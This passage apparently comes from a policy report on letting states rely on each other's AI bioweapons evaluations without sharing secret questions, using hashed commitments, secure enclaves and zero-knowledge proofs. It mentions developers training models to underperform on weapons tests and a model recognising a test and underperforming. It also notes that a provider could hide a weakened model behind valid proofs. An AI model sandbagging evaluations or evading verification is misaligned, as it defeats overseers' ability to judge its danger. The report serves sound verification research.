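The most useful metadata for B would be the number of questions in each cell of the threat-model grid, the share that novices answer correctly using only the internet, and how often two experts agree on the right answer. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests publishing one real question with the hazardous detail removed, such as the name of the virus. B could use this to spot an obvious mismatch, such as a test mostly about planning when B worries about laboratory work. But B can't tell from one good example whether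 the other 299 questions are as good.

The Forum sorts information about biological tests into three tiers according to who may see it. The public gets the research question, the general method, the participants' background and the main findings. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, also get the detailed methods and analysis. Private question sets and exploitable weaknesses in a model go only to people who need them for a decision.

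Thurnherr's proposal covers what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. They should share information by default if it contains no company secrets and a leak could neither help someone build more capable AI nor threaten national security. Evaluation standards and software for running tests meet these conditions. The institutes should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, and test results once the model is on the market. By default, they should not give the Network results from before a model's release or access to the model itself, though a close ally might receive them.

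Recognition is most useful before a model is released. Thurnherr would withhold pre-release results from the Network, so recognition would probably have to begin between pairs of close allies. The US government has also become more secretive since Thurnherr wrote; for example, it has not published its testing framework.

The Forum, whose members are developers, would let developers receive private question sets when a decision depends on it, but ISED wants impartial bodies, such as the Network's institutes, to hold questions back. ISED's approach is safer for weapons tests, because a developer that has the questions could train its next model to fail them. A developer can usually fix a weakness from a description, without seeing the questions.

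Each additional institute that receives the test material also makes a leak more likely. If each had a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak among ten institutes would be about 18 per cent.

### Harmless substitute tasks

If a task is harmless, both states can see all of it. The Boston laboratory trial, for example, used a harmless virus. Two states could give such a task to their own novices, then openly compare the recruits, the grading and the success rates.

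The weak point is how well the substitute represents the weapon. A can partly check this in private by testing eight models on both the substitute and A's own secret questions, then telling B only how closely the two sets of scores match. A close match would support using the substitute for similar models.

Developers can unintentionally break the link between a model's score on the substitute task and its dangerous abilities. The Forum mentions that some may exclude subjects such as virology from a model's training data. That model might be good at general laboratory work but know little about dangerous viruses, so the substitute would overstate the danger. The substitute could understate the danger of a model with extra training in virology, which would be a more serious error. The states would also have to replace the task regularly to prevent contamination.

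### Scores on reference models

The statistical comparison in the previous section uses only each state's scores on the reference models, so neither state has to reveal its questions. Both states should lock their scores before revealing them, so that neither can copy the other. A state could also test the reference models with unusual effort because it knows the other will compare the results. To prevent this, a neutral body could disguise the models' names and mix them with other models, although an experienced tester might recognise a well-known model from its style.

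### Reviewers and third parties

A few cleared experts from B could read A's questions in A's building and leave without copies, so B's government would get only their opinion. They could catch problems that don't show up in the scores, such as a question set with no photographs of failed experiments.

*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for keeping benchmarks private, lets auditors check a dataset without exposing it, but warns that such limited audits may miss problems with the questions.

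States that don't trust each other's reviewers could appoint a third party. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, served as the third party in Trask and colleagues' pilot. It encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests running tests in a data centre that both sides trust, but warns that it may be hard to confirm that the right model is inside.

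### Commitments

A commitment stops A from showing reviewers a better set of questions than the one it used. A puts each question through a public formula, called a hash function, that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the text. A first adds a long random number to each question. Otherwise B could guess a short question and check whether the guess had the same fingerprint. A sends B the fingerprints before A tests any model.

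Reviewers can later pick questions at random, recompute their fingerprints and check them against B's list. If A committed to 300 questions and 30 of them were worthless, reviewers who read 30 at random would have about a 4 per cent chance of missing all the worthless ones.

A commitment shows that nobody changed the questions afterwards, but not that they measure the right thing. State A could also commit to several sets of questions and later open the one with the most convenient result, so State B should accept only one commitment per test.

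Developers can also commit to a model by fingerprinting its weights, as in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They do this before the auditor chooses the questions, so they cannot tune the model to the test. The auditor never sees the weights, but the developer sees the questions, so an institute could safely use each secret question only once.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret number the manufacturer built into it. Both sides check this signature before the developer sends in the weights and the institute sends in its questions. Only the agreed results come out. Either side can also hide parts of its own code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.

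*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer that never sees the questions can't train its model to underperform on them.

Trask and colleagues describe their pilot as the first to protect a leading developer's weights and another organisation's secret benchmark at the same time. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one Nvidia H100 processor. AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute used a separate secret set of questions about harmful content in Singapore. A 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a very small model, and five rows of data.

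The computing overhead is under 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle. The largest models would also need many connected processors, which the team has not yet tried.

AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions.

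Two states would have even less reason to trust the chipmakers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips that Trask and colleagues describe, are all American, so a government that distrusts the United States might fear that Washington could compel them to help. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier design for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, also depends on trusted hardware makers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the problem as nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but expresses doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states.

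Secrecy can also worry the developer's side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) asks how a state that can't see the questions can be sure they won't extract more information than they should. Limiting the output to a short list of scores would help. Hardware can do little for human uplift trials, because the participants have to read the tasks and the model's answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

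A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. An AI developer can publish a fingerprint of a model's weights and attach a proof to each answer. A checker can then confirm that the fingerprinted model gave that answer, without seeing the weights.

The largest demonstration is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. It handled Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open-weight model. On one H100 it processed about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anyone could check the 19-megabyte proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved answers from 32-billion-parameter models, but its proofs do not hide the weights, so it suits open-weight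 models.

| System | Model size | Cost of proving | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing | At most 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Does not hide the weights |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the parts of the model it covered | The developer sees the questions |

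*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the model's layers, but in a single run.

The cost is manageable for question sets. At Solberg's 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, proving 300 answers would cost about $19. Agent tests are much harder to prove. At FlashProve's speed, one processor would need more than five days to prove one hacking attempt of 50 million tokens, even if the system could handle a text that long.

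These proofs can't yet hide A's questions from B, because anyone who checks a FlashProve proof needs the question and the answer as well as the fingerprint (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). The proofs are more useful to A, which could use them to check that the model it tested is the one the developer offers the public.

FlashProve also proves the answers of a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinarily generated replies matched the copy's preferred words throughout. This is unsurprising because, as Solberg relays, the copy's preferred word differed from the 16-bit model's at about 7 per cent of positions in one set of texts. At that rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token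 replies would match throughout.

A whole-number copy of a model may differ from the ordinary version much less in test scores than in exact wording. Solberg's whole-number copies of two models scored within 1.7 points of the ordinary versions on two public benchmarks. An institute could therefore test the copy, then use harmless questions to check that it and the public model score similarly.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the copy by proving randomly chosen parts of the model's ordinary calculation. At the default settings, however, a developer could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass.

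*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can hide a small model inside the declared structure of a large one and still produce valid proofs, because the proofs cover whatever weights the provider committed to. In a weapons test, a developer could submit a weakened model and produce a valid proof for every answer, so A would have to check that the answers the public receives carry proofs for the tested model's fingerprint.

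### An exchange that reveals no question

Suppose states A and B each have 300 secret biology questions, and B wants to know whether it can rely on A's clearance of a new model. They have agreed on an equivalence margin of 10 points.

1. They exchange written descriptions of their threat models, the number of questions in each cell, and a few invented examples. Both cover novices doing laboratory work with safeguards off.
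2. Each sends the other fingerprints of its questions, scoring guide and settings. The developer sends both states a fingerprint of the new model.
3. They pick eight reference models by lot from a longer list of open-weight models near the threshold.
4. Each tests the eight models, sends a fingerprint of its scores and then reveals them. The scores are those in the previous section's table, so for the next model A should read between about 1 point lower and 9 points higher than B.
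5. They put both sets of questions and both sets of elicitation settings into an enclave and run every combination on reference model 6. Only the four scores come out.
6. A tests the new model and sends B the score, which is 22 per cent.

The enclave gives these scores, in per cent:

| | A's settings | B's settings |
|---|---|---|
| A's questions | 44 | 39 |
| B's questions | 43 | 38 |

A's settings raise the score by 5 points on either set of questions, and A's questions raise it by only 1 point. The gap therefore comes mostly from A's better elicitation, which B could not have learned from the final scores alone. In Trask and colleagues' pilot, people graded the answers outside the enclave. This step goes further, so the states would also need an automated grader that both trust.

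From A's score of 22, B can expect that its own protocol would give the new model between 13 and 23 per cent. If B's threshold is 35, it can accept the clearance for this type of test. No question has left either state in readable form, but several things remain unproved:

- Both sets of questions may miss the same danger.
- A may have tested the new model less carefully than the reference models.
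- The new model may have recognised the test and underperformed.
- The developer may release different weights from those it fingerprinted.
- The enclave's manufacturer or host may have interfered.
- A low score may not mean low uplift, since the states compared no human trials.

### What the results give away

Scores can help an attacker even if the questions stay secret. Thurnherr warns that leaked results could guide malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising, and that a high risk estimate could give them a reason to seek access to a model. The separate scores for each cell, which B needs most, are also the most useful to an attacker. An attacker who learns that a model is good at production but poor at planning an attack knows which part still needs a human expert. A should therefore send the separate scores to B in confidence and publish only a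 general finding.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators decide how much to disclose based on the result. Some experts it consulted want more openness when an evaluator claims a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If the model crosses a threshold, the evaluator might publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible for each report, but readers would soon learn that a short report means a dangerous model. A could avoid this by publishing equally short reports on every model and giving the details only to B.

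Song points out that if an honest developer sometimes fails to produce a proof because its model's ordinary arithmetic has diverged from the whole-number copy, each failure reveals a little about the model's hidden calculations. Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights, according to Infobae.

Developers can learn from repeated scores as well. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. In a weapons test, a developer would prefer the lowest score. If 27 equally able versions each had a true score of 50 per cent on 300 questions, and their errors were independent, the lowest score would be about 6 points too low by chance. A should limit the number of versions it tests and tell B how many there were.

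Rounding the scores would reveal less but weaken the comparison. If A and B round to the nearest 5 points, rounding can change the gap between their scores by up to 5 points, which is half the agreed margin.

### Whether B has to see the questions

The main argument for disclosure is that two protocols can agree because they have the same fault. If A and B both took their ideas about laboratory work from the same advisers, their tests could give matching scores on every reference model and still miss how a new model helps beginners. Only someone who read the questions could notice this. The Network's members have also agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, and other states can't repeat a test if its questions are secret. ISED accepts that vetted recipients with a legitimate need may see dangerous datasets.

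However, B mainly needs to know whether A's test would give the same result as its own, and comparing results measures that directly. National measurement institutes compare their results without adopting each other's equipment. Thurnherr adds that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture". Two separately written question sets that give the same result are better evidence than one set that both states have read and approved.

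Comparing results is probably enough for a narrow claim, such as that A's automated test gives scores within 10 points of B's on models like those already tested. It is not enough for a model with new abilities, or for human trials, which few states can afford to run twice. In those cases, B should ask A to let reviewers read a random sample of its committed questions, tasks and transcripts. Letting a few reviewers read the sample in A's building would create much less risk than sending B a copy of everything.

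A state with no protocol of its own cannot compare results, because it has no scores to set beside A's. Its options are to send reviewers, rely on a third party's review, or take A's word.
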